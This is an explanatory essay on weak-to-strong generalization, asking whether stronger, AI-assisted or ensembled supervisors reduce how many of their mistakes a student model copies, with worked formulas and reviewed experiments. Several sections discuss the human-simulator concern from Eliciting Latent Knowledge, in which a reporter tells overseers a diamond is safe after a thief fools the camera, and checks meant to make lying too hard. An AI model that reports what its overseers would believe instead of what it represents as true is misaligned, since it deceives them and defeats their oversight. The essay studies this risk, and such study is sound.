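# Whether stronger or ensembled supervisors reduce student imitation of supervisor-specific errors

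## How a student can match its supervisor, and how copied mistakes are counted

Many machine-learning models learn from labels. A person or another model labels each of many items with an answer, and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The supervisor is whatever supplies the labels, whether a person, a model, or a combination, and the student is the model that learns from them. Supervisors make mistakes. A student trained on flawed labels may still learn the task and answer correctly where its supervisor was wrong, but it may also learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

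AI safety researchers are particularly interested in students that are more capable than their supervisors. People supervising such a student will unknowingly give it some wrong labels, and they want it to do better than those labels. An obvious remedy is to improve the supervisor. A developer can give a human supervisor AI assistance, combine several supervisors' answers into one label (an ensemble), or train a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before (bootstrapping). Any of these may make the labels more accurate, but the effect on the student is less clear. It may have fewer mistakes to copy, or it may copy a more complicated supervisor just as closely. To find out, researchers need a setting where they know the correct answers and a way to count copied mistakes.

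### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model to supervise a large one. The small model stood in for people and the large one for a model far more capable than they are, because nobody can yet test how people would supervise such a model.

The researchers first create a supervisor by fine-tuning a small language model (training it further) on correct labels for half of a dataset. The supervisor then answers the other half, which it has not seen, and its answers, some of them wrong, become the weak labels. Next, the researchers fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This correct-label control shows how well the large model can do the task and which mistakes it makes with no supervisor to copy.

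Burns and colleagues ran these steps on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. They turned every language dataset into a two-answer task. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to mark as right or wrong. They also balanced the two classes, so that guessing scores 50%. Both choices make copied mistakes easier to count.

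Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (control accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the control 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and control, so the PGR is 50%. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that matches the control has a PGR of 100%. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a much stronger vision model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test pictures, the student on 64.2% and the control on 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. Because PGR measures each student against its own control, a less accurate student can have a higher PGR. A second, weaker student was right on only 60.7% of the pictures, but its control was right on only 63.7%, so its PGR was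 57.8%.

Students usually score between their supervisor and the control, and *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between weakly supervised students and models that learn from correct labels. It is surprising that students beat their supervisors at all, since training pushes them only to fit the supervisor's labels, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tries to explain this. But plain fine-tuning can also overfit the supervisor's errors, as *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes. PGR doesn't show how much of this overfitting occurs, because when a student recovers half of the gap, the remaining half may consist of the supervisor's mistakes or of the student's own.

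### Two strategies that fit the same labels

A supervisor might label most answers to science questions correctly but believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A more knowledgeable student could fit this supervisor's labels by direct reporting, which means answering with whatever the student itself represents as true, or by supervisor simulation, which means answering with whatever the supervisor would say. When the supervisor is right and the student has also learned the correct answer, both strategies produce the same output. On the Great Wall question, a student that has learned the correct answer would give it under direct reporting but repeat the supervisor's mistake under supervisor simulation.

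Much of the worry that training will produce a human simulator comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, learns to answer questions about what is happening in the vault, using training labels from people who watched the video. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the system's own picture of events into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

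If the people who label the training examples never make a mistake, a student that reports the truth and a student that simulates the labellers fit the labels equally well, and which one emerges depends on what kind of solution the training process tends to find. If 30% of the labels are wrong in a predictable way, a student that always reports the truth matches 70% of them, while a perfect simulator matches all of them, and training rewards matching the labels. If the mistakes are random, nothing in an item indicates whether its label is wrong, so a simulator gains nothing from them unless it memorises individual training items.

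Christiano and colleagues spent little time on labelling mistakes. They thought that several methods might remove or tolerate them, and that the problem that remains with perfect labels was more likely to be the fundamental obstacle. They also expected a training method that favours the direct translator on perfect labels to still favour it when the labels contain a few errors. They estimated that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, it can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Error rates in weak-to-strong training can be far higher than that. AlexNet, for example, was wrong on more than four pictures in ten.

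Burns and colleagues cite the human simulator as a way their students could fail. They caution that copying may be a smaller problem in their experiments than it will be under human supervision. Their large models had no particular practice in imitating small models, but future models that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Good results with model supervisors may therefore be too optimistic.

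Direct reporting does not guarantee a correct answer either, because a student may represent something false as true. If its supervisor makes the same mistake, direct reporting and imitating the supervisor give the same wrong answer. A student can therefore share its supervisor's mistake without having copied it, which is one reason to check where each mistake comes from.

### Where a mistake comes from

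Supervisor-specific errors are systematic mistakes that a different, equally accurate supervisor would not make. For example, one annotator may accept long answers too readily, while another who is equally accurate overall may accept confident answers too readily. A vote among enough different annotators can remove these errors, which is why Christiano and colleagues recommend labels from different people.

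A shared error is a mistake that several supervisors make on the same item, for example because all the annotators learned the same misconception at school. Combining their answers by vote does not remove it. Shared errors are also hard to notice. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies supervisors that predict numerical values and shows that their disagreements reveal only how each supervisor's error differs from the others' errors. An error common to all of them does not affect these disagreements, so it cannot be detected from the supervisors' answers alone, however many supervisors there are.

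The student would also make some mistakes without the supervisor, because the item is too hard or because it had already learned something false. The correct-label control, which is the same model trained on correct labels, helps identify these mistakes because it tends to get the same items wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted test items into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the control were right or wrong. Where the supervisor was wrong and the control was right, the student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, averaged over 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models. It repeated the supervisor's mistake on the remaining 28% or so. Those items are the best candidates for real copying, though some may only reflect chance differences between two training runs.

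### Counting copied errors

Copied errors are the share of all items on which the supervisor and student are both wrong and, if more than one wrong answer is possible, give the same one. The term slightly overstates copying, because it includes mistakes the student would have made anyway. The copying rate is the fraction of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats.

In a two-answer task, both follow from three numbers that researchers often publish: supervisor accuracy *s*, student accuracy *t*, and agreement *a*, the share of items on which the two give the same answer. Every item falls into one of four groups. Let R be the share on which both are right, W the share on which both are wrong, P the share on which only the supervisor is right, and Q the share on which only the student is right. Then:

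s = R + P

t = R + Q

a = R + W

R + P + Q + W = 1

W counts towards agreement because, with only two answers available, two wrong answers must be the same. Adding the first two lines gives s + t = 2R + P + Q. The sum P + Q is the share of items on which the two disagree, which is 1 − a, so R = (s + t + a − 1)/2. Subtracting R from *a* leaves

**W = (a + 1 − s − t)/2**

and the copying rate is W/(1 − s). Burns and colleagues measure the copying rate directly when they compute agreement only on the items that the supervisor got wrong.

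The two accuracies put only loose bounds on copying. With a supervisor at 70% and a student at 75%, agreement can lie anywhere between 45% and 95%, and copied errors anywhere between none and 25% of all items. PGR is the same throughout that range, so measuring copying requires knowing the agreement. The two can't both be right on more items than the supervisor gets right, so if agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, at least the excess must be shared wrong answers. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above supervisor accuracy. Students can also copy errors when agreement is lower. At 65% agreement in the same example, copied errors are still 10% of items.

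When a task has more than two possible answers, supervisor and student can both be wrong in different ways, just as two chess players can both miss the best move and play different bad ones. If D is the share of items on which this happens, the copied errors are (a + 1 − s − t − D)/2, and the two-answer formula overstates them by D/2. Goel and colleagues criticise an established measure, error consistency, on similar grounds, because two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score on it. Counting copied errors item by item is safest. A matching mistake is stronger evidence of copying when there are more options. If two models err independently and pick among the wrong options at random, their mistakes always match with two options, but match only a third of the time with four and a ninth of the time with ten.

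### Fewer copied errors, a higher copying rate

Consider a hypothetical two-answer task in which a developer strengthens the supervisor and trains the same kind of student again.

| Share of all items, unless noted | Original supervisor | Strengthened supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy (s) | 70% | 80% |
| Student accuracy (t) | 75% | 82% |
| Agreement (a) | 85% | 90% |
| Supervisor's mistakes (1 − s) | 30% | 20% |
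| Copied errors (W) | 20% | 14% |
| Supervisor's mistakes that the student avoids | 10% | 6% |
| Student wrong where the supervisor is right | 5% | 4% |
| Copying rate, as a share of the supervisor's mistakes | 67% | 70% |

With the original supervisor, the student copies errors on (0.85 + 1 − 0.70 − 0.75)/2 = 0.20 of all examples, which is 0.20/0.30 = 67% of the supervisor's errors. With the strengthened supervisor, it copies errors on (0.90 + 1 − 0.80 − 0.82)/2 = 0.14 of all examples, which is 0.14/0.20 = 70% of the supervisor's errors. Copied errors fell by six points and the student became more accurate, but it repeats a slightly larger fraction of its supervisor's remaining mistakes.

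This is a success for someone who cares how often the student gives a wrong answer that it took from its supervisor, but it won't reassure someone who fears that the student is learning to simulate its supervisor. Whether a stronger supervisor reduces copying is therefore two questions, one about the number of copied errors and one about the copying rate. The number is the supervisor's error rate multiplied by the copying rate. Had the copying rate stayed at 67%, copied errors would have fallen to 13.3%, so the whole improvement here comes from the supervisor making fewer mistakes, and the higher copying rate offset a little of it. If strengthening had cut the supervisor's mistakes only from 30% to 25%, a copying rate above 80% would have cancelled the gain.

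PGR would also be confusing. If the control scores 90%, PGR drops from 25% to 20% even though the student improves by seven points, because a better supervisor leaves a smaller gap to recover.

Chance does not explain the higher copying rate either. If their mistakes were unrelated, two models with the original accuracies would agree on 60% of items, and two with the new accuracies would agree on 69%. Error consistency, which is the agreement above this baseline divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, still rises from 0.63 to 0.68.

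Even so, the copying rate can rise without the student imitating its supervisor more closely. Suppose the original supervisor gets 30 of 100 items wrong, and the student copies 20 of those mistakes and avoids 10. A stronger supervisor then corrects 6 of the copied mistakes and 4 of the avoided ones. That leaves 20 mistakes, of which the student copies 14. The copying rate has risen from 67% to 70%, although the student's answers on those 20 items have not changed.

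## Three views of what a better supervisor changes

It is undisputed that a supervisor who makes fewer mistakes leaves the student fewer to copy, but there are three views of how the student responds to the mistakes that remain. On the first, these mistakes are harder to predict than the old ones, so the student falls back on what it already represents as true. On the second, the student still learns to predict its supervisor, which has only become more complicated. On the third, either can happen, depending on which mistakes remain and whether the student can learn them. These are lines of argument more than rival camps, and Burns and colleagues provide material for all three, while Christiano and colleagues provide it for the first two.

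### A better supervisor is harder to imitate

Burns and colleagues start from the idea that a large pretrained model doesn't need its supervisor to teach it the task. If it can write complicated code, they reason, it should also know whether that code does what the user asked for. The weak labels only have to draw out this knowledge. But to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, the student may have to learn where that supervisor goes wrong. They conjecture that students improve more on their supervisors when the supervisors' mistakes are harder to imitate.

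The first view adds that strengthening a supervisor makes its mistakes harder to imitate. Suppose five annotators are each wrong on 20% of items, each because of a different bias, and their mistakes are independent. In 10,000 labels, one annotator makes about 2,000 mistakes, all following the same bias. A majority vote is wrong only where at least three of the five are wrong, which is 5.8% of items, or about 580 mistakes. To predict these, a student must learn the biases of all five annotators and work out where they coincide. Ten different trios can outvote the other two annotators, and each trio does so on only about 51 items. The student therefore has a more complicated pattern to learn and fewer examples to learn it from. (Shared errors would make a real vote less effective.)

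AI assistance might have a similar effect. Scalable oversight refers to methods that strengthen human supervision, often with AI. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike (2023) suggests several ways to combine these methods with weak-to-strong training. For example, people could judge debates between two AI systems, and a strong model could then learn from those judgments with whatever training method best helps it generalize beyond its labels.

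Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction. In one of their proposals, a person splits a task into parts for a language model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the person and the model together. They suggest adding noise to the labels, hoping the student will learn something more robust than a simulation of this combined supervisor. Burns and colleagues had already tried adding random noise to ordinary weak labels. Their students became worse at simulating the labels, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end.

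Leike also argues that developers can make lying too difficult for a model by checking its claims in many ways. They can ask the same question in different forms, compare the model's work on a whole task with its work on the parts, or compare its claims with what they know about its internal workings. Each added check raises the ability a model needs to lie consistently, and enough checks may raise it beyond what the best models have. A student that simulates its supervisor faces a related difficulty if the supervisor compares the student's answers across many questions, because the simulated answers must then be consistent with one another.

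Neither Leike nor Radhakrishnan and colleagues claim that a stronger supervisor is harder to predict, but Christiano and colleagues come closer when they discuss penalising a model for computing time. A human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the direct translator can reuse what the underlying system has already worked out, so the penalty might favour the direct translator. If the person reasons for longer, with AI assistants, simulating that person should take longer too. Christiano and colleagues found a time penalty more promising than a complexity penalty, though it fails if the training questions are so easy that simulation still takes little computing time.

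Their practical advice also leans towards the first view. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would push debate and similar methods as far as they could and hide some of the training data from the underlying system, so it could not be sure what the human evaluators were able to notice.

### The student learns the better supervisor instead

The second view starts from the fact that training rewards students for matching the labels, regardless of their source. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate them perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Their students trained on limited data and made only a few passes through it. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, concludes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at predicting its labels. More capable students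 will probably predict them better.

The same argument applies to an ensemble. Its vote is another rule for turning items into labels, and a student with enough data can learn that rule too.

A small calculation shows how much a stronger supervisor might help. Imagine an idealised student that weighs two explanations of its labels in a two-answer task. The first is that the labels are true apart from unpredictable slips, which leads to direct reporting. The second is a full account of the supervisor, which predicts every label exactly but takes *C* more bits of information to describe. If the supervisor is wrong at rate *e*, the first explanation leaves an average of H(e) bits of each label unexplained, where

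H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With *n* labels, simulation becomes the better explanation once

**n × H(e) > C**

Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe one annotator's bias. That annotator is wrong 20% of the time, so H(e) is 0.72 and simulating the annotator becomes the shorter explanation after about 14,000 labels. Describing the majority vote of five such annotators takes about 50,000 bits, plus a trivial amount for the voting rule. The vote is wrong 5.8% of the time, so H(e) is 0.32 and simulating the vote becomes the shorter explanation after about 157,000 labels. The figure of 10,000 bits is invented, and training a neural network doesn't select the shortest explanation this precisely. In this example, the ensemble protects the student for about eleven times as many labels, as the first view would predict, but the protection still runs out, as the second view would predict.

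Giving each label less weight in training also only delays simulation. Halving the weight doubles the number of labels it takes before training favors simulation. To rule out simulation permanently in this model, a developer would have to cap the labels' total influence, for example by giving later labels less and less weight. The cap would also limit how much the student could learn from the correct labels.

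Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on mistakes in the labels. They consider a series of better supervisors for the vault and ask whether a human simulator could still fit the training data from each. In one version, the person operating the vault deliberately tries to fool an observer and then labels what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who checks only a few of the others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, but a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right.

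They then give the operator AI assistants, which they assume for the sake of argument are honest and as useful as anyone could hope. People now understand more, so the reporter that fits the labels is no longer one that simulates their old beliefs but one that simulates their new, AI-assisted beliefs. That reporter will still answer that the diamond is safe when a thief relies on physics that neither the people nor their assistants understand.

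Christiano and colleagues doubt that it will always be practical for the assistants to teach people everything the underlying system knows. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, may give the system some knowledge using far fewer resources than people and their assistants would need to acquire it through anything resembling ordinary science. They also don't think that using many labellers would solve the problem. People who understand different things could each label the cases they understand, but a reporter could simulate their combined understanding just as it could simulate one person's.

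People may also be easier to simulate than their complexity suggests. A system that predicts the world well probably already contains a good model of human behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter trained alongside it could reuse that model. AI assistance could even make the supervisor easier to simulate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that scalable oversight often uses the system being supervised, for example by making it argue against another copy of itself. The student may then be unusually good at predicting the AI part of its supervisor.

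### It depends on which mistakes remain

How easily a student learns a mistake depends partly on the student. Burns and colleagues expect that if two strong models are equally good at a task but one is much better at imitating the weak labels, the better imitator will generalise less well, at least with plain fine-tuning. If so, a developer could strengthen the supervisor in the same way for both students and get different results.

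The kind of mistake matters too. If a supervisor's mistakes are random, more data should help the student, because the correct labels all follow the same underlying rule. A simulator can only memorise random mistakes, and in the calculation above a list of them takes about n × H(e) bits. The list grows as fast as the benefit of simulation, so simulation never has an advantage, however much data there is.

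This makes the effect of a more accurate supervisor hard to predict. Consider a supervisor that is wrong on 20% of items. Half of its mistakes are random slips, and the other half come from accepting long answers too readily. Assume that the student copies every length mistake, ignores every slip and makes no mistakes of its own, and that the correct-label control is always right. The developer can either remove the slips by adding a second reading or remove the length bias by adding an AI assistant that warns about length.

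| | Original supervisor | Slips removed | Length bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Student accuracy | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Copied errors, as a share of all items | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Copying rate, as a share of the supervisor's mistakes | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| PGR | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The second reading and the warning about length each halve the supervisor's mistakes, but only the warning reduces the errors the student copies, and it removes all of them. Strengthening a supervisor can also add mistakes, for instance when an AI assistant persuades a person to abandon a correct answer. The student may find these new mistakes easier to learn than the old ones.

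The third view predicts very little until someone can say in advance which mistakes a given student will learn. Theorists have tried to predict these mistakes by asking whether a student can fit a mistake without also getting similar items wrong that the supervisor got right.

### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about which mistakes a stronger supervisor stops making. The first view is right only if they are mistakes students would have copied. This is plausible for an ensemble when each member has its own bias, but less so when most members share one, because the errors that survive the vote may then follow a simple pattern that any student could learn. Someone who holds the second view can accept that the vote removes many errors students would have copied and still expect the student to learn any pattern in the remaining ones.

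The three views also differ on whether a student can learn the mistakes that remain. On the first view, these mistakes are too rare and too complicated to be worth learning. On the second, a student could still learn them, because describing five annotators takes at most about five times as much information as describing one, and developers may increase their models and datasets by far more than that. On the third, the number of remaining mistakes doesn't determine whether the student learns them, because a student that would copy a hundred mistakes about long answers would be unharmed by a hundred random ones.

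The views differ most over what happens with more data or a larger student. The first view predicts that copying will stay low, at least at any scale developers are likely to reach. The second predicts that copying will return, even if a stronger supervisor suppresses it for a while. The third predicts that with more data, the student will again copy the mistakes it can learn, while the random ones will average out. A larger student could copy less because it may know more about the task, or more because it may be better at predicting its supervisor. An experiment with one student and one amount of data may therefore show that a stronger supervisor reduces copying without showing whether the reduction would last at a larger scale.

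## Which mistakes students copy and which they ignore

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained students of many sizes and varied the kind of mistake in the labels. Their experiments are still a good place to start testing the three views, because few later researchers have counted copied mistakes directly.

### Copying in ordinary weak-to-strong training

With plain fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues often found that the student agreed with its supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was correct. They found this on the language tasks, chess and chatbot preferences, at every model size. In a task with two possible answers, this means that the supervisor also made more than half of the student's mistakes.

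Some students got worse during training. On the preference task, the researchers trained students on each comparison only once. If the student was not much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy usually rose throughout. If it was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of that single pass. Because no comparison was repeated, memorising individual labels can't alone explain the decline. These students were apparently learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new comparisons.

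Stopping training at the best moment, as judged by the correct answers, would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. A real developer would not have those answers, but could stop when the student best matches weak labels held back from training. On the language tasks, this method still gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment.

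Yet larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because every student was trained to match its supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do it. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. This is consistent with the overfitting, because a large student might copy 40% of its supervisor's mistakes halfway through training and 50% at the end, while a small one copies 70% throughout.

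The trend probably overstates how much less the larger students imitate, because a larger model would also make fewer of these mistakes on its own. Suppose that, after training on correct labels, a small model would still make half of the supervisor's mistakes and a large model only 20%. If training on the supervisor's labels makes each student copy 30% of the mistakes it would otherwise have avoided, the small student repeats 65% of the supervisor's mistakes and the large one 44%, even though both are equally prone to copying. Burns and colleagues did not use the correct-label control to separate copied mistakes from those the students would have made anyway.

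Students can agree less with their supervisors without giving better answers. On chess, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but they recovered less of the gap, and with the smallest supervisors, student accuracy hardly changed with student size. Some large students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

These experiments also varied the supervisor's size. On both the language tasks and chess, PGR rose with supervisor size, so better supervisors helped students close a larger share of a smaller gap. Agreement was also higher when supervisor and student were closer in size. Some of that increase is inevitable because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show whether students repeated a larger or smaller fraction of the better supervisor's mistakes.

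### Training a student to trust its own answers

Burns and colleagues could also reduce copying without changing the supervisor. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target for each item is the supervisor's label, given as a probability. Their confidence loss mixes this label with the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a 90% probability that an answer is right, while the student leans towards wrong, which is rounded to 0. If α, the weight on the student's own answer, is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training pushes the student towards wrong. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.45, which also favours the student's answer. The researchers capped α at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student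 had already learned what the task was from the weak labels before its own answers counted fully. They set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as right and half as wrong, which suits tasks with two balanced classes but would be hard to extend to open-ended answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement between student and supervisor fell, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases it fell below the student's own accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it should help most when the student is much more capable than its supervisor.

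EleutherAI later used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of them, but the average benefit was not statistically significant. This is a weak test, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at a comparable difference in size. Goel and colleagues' students repeated about 28% of avoidable mistakes even though they were also trained with a confidence loss, which encourages disagreement with the supervisor.

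These results make supervisors harder to compare, because the same student can copy many or few of the same supervisor's mistakes depending on the training method. A developer who strengthens the supervisor and changes the loss at the same time can't tell which change reduced copying.

### Supervisors with chosen mistakes

To find out which mistakes students learn, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors, starting with a kind that the student could copy exactly. The supervisors and the student were linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized language model's internal features for a set of science questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features, while the student used all of them and could copy the supervisor by ignoring the rest.

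The supervisors learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions. Students trained on those labels barely improved on their supervisors. The students agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. They still disagreed sometimes, probably because they had limited data and the researchers applied light regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions).

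Supervisors with more features could draw on more information, but their mistakes still followed a rule that the student could reproduce. This supports the view that a student will learn to imitate a better supervisor just as it learned to imitate the original one.

The researchers then replaced these supervisors' labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves, as expected if random mistakes average out.

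In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The students came close to the accuracy of the original 300-feature supervisor, having ignored the random mistakes and copied the systematic ones. Strengthening the noisy supervisor by removing only the random flips would therefore have made its labels more accurate but hardly improved the student. The same happened in the earlier hypothetical example, where a second reading removed an annotator's slips but not the bias towards long answers.

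Burns and colleagues next returned to the language datasets and fine-tuned whole models. They started from correct labels and flipped as many as a real small supervisor would have got wrong, but chose which ones to flip in five different ways:

- at random
- on the items with the longest prompts
- on the items with the shortest prompts
- on the items where the correct-label control was least confident
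- on the items where the control was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. When the mistakes came from a real small model, students often improved for a while and then began to learn them. When labels were flipped on the longest prompts, students began to learn the mistakes much sooner, since prompt length is an easy rule to pick up. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

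In their most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt as someone's opinion, then asked for the student's. The student could match the supervisor's labels perfectly by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the students did improve on their supervisors in several tasks. In real supervision, the prompt doesn't contain the supervisor's answer, so this test shows only what happens when imitation is as easy as possible.

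### Why added noise did not help

The results with the artificial supervisors suggest that students improve more when their supervisors' mistakes are harder to imitate. But making a supervisor harder to predict doesn't necessarily help, since students did not become more accurate when Burns and colleagues added random noise to ordinary weak labels.

The 300-feature supervisor suggests why. Random flips partly hide the supervisor's pattern, but a student with enough labels can still find it. We can roughly estimate how many labels that takes by returning to the annotator in the earlier calculation, who is wrong on 20% of items and whose bias takes 10,000 bits to describe. If a developer flips a random 20% of this annotator's labels, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the labels end up wrong. A student that reports the truth then leaves H(0.32), or 0.90 bits, of each label unexplained. A student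 that simulates the annotator leaves H(0.2), or 0.72 bits, because it can't predict the added flips. Simulation therefore saves 0.18 bits per label and becomes the better explanation after about 55,000 labels, compared with 14,000 without the flips. The flips delay simulation about fourfold, but they also make the correct labels less informative.

The noise experiments show that making labels harder to predict is not enough to prevent imitation if the supervisor's systematic mistakes remain. But noise may be a poor substitute for a stronger supervisor, because it leaves the bias as simple as before, whereas an ensemble or an AI assistant may replace it with something more complicated and harder to imitate. The experiments were also preliminary, and the researchers had not tuned them carefully.

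### What research on noisy labels adds

Researchers who study noisy labels distinguish random noise, where every label is equally likely to be wrong, from instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a mistake depends on the item. A small model's mistakes are instance-dependent, and Burns and colleagues consider them much harder to handle than random ones. They tried a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels and several standard forms of regularisation, and found no significant improvement.

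*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can still learn when random wrong labels outnumber correct ones, though they need more data. In a ten-class task where only 30% of labels are correct, each of the other nine classes receives less than 8% of labels if the errors are spread evenly, so the correct class is still the most common label for any kind of item. The same evidence covers wrong labels that favour easily confused classes. But if a supervisor gets every long item wrong, the most common label for long items is wrong, even if 80% of all labels are correct.

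Whether a student copies a mistake also depends on how long it has trained. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies language models that learn arithmetic from examples, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000 of training on addition, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled examples. It memorised the wrong answers only later, and even then it was almost always right on new problems, because a random mistake contains no information about other sums. But if the mistakes follow a rule, a student that learns the rule will apply it to new items.

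For the same reason, a mistake's effect may depend on how much of the solution it affects. *Shape of Thought* (2025), which reviews this literature, reports that language models tolerate many isolated slips in worked solutions, such as a single miscalculation, but are very sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil every later step. An assistant that catches a supervisor's arithmetic slips may therefore help a student less than one that catches a smaller number of logical errors.

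*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models overfit to their supervisors' wrong answers in mathematics, but that filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that students do badly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and raised PGR to as much as 100% for some models. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the items on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

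Which mistakes a student learns also depends on the items the supervisor labels. A classifier might learn to recognise cows partly by the pasture behind them, and then fail on cows in a desert. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied supervisors with this kind of bias. In theory, it found, students with enough labels always beat their supervisors if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. As the difference in frequency grows, students tend to gain less, and they may fail to beat their supervisors even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image benchmarks supported this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the data changed in broader ways, students trained in the standard way often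 did worse than their supervisors. A strengthened supervisor that looks safe on familiar items may therefore pass on more mistakes when a developer uses it on new ones.

A student that gives a wrong answer may still represent the right one. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models trained on arithmetic with about 80% wrong labels can recover the correct rule internally, but that fitting the wrong labels suppresses that rule in their answers.

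Burns and colleagues found something similar with a weak supervisor's mistakes. They trained a simple classifier on a large model's internal features, using correct labels, and it was right 72% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the large model on the weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's features. One would expect this if some students' features encode the correct answer even when their output copies the supervisor's error, although the researchers needed correct labels to train the classifier.

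### Learning the habits of individual annotators

A student can simulate a human supervisor only if it can learn that person's habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether BERT, an early pretrained language model, could do so. They used three datasets in which paid annotators had written the questions or sentences. In two of the datasets, a few people had written most of the examples.

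The researchers first told the model who had written each example. This raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The model could also recognise the five most productive CommonsenseQA annotators from the text alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It performed poorly on MNLI, where 380 people had written about 400,000 examples and the most productive wrote a smaller share.

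Finally, Geva and colleagues tested the model on people whose examples it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. To check whether the new annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive annotators and moved 10% to 30% of each one's examples into the training set, keeping its size fixed. Accuracy on the rest of that person's examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the earlier drop came from the model's lack of exposure to the annotator rather than from especially hard examples.

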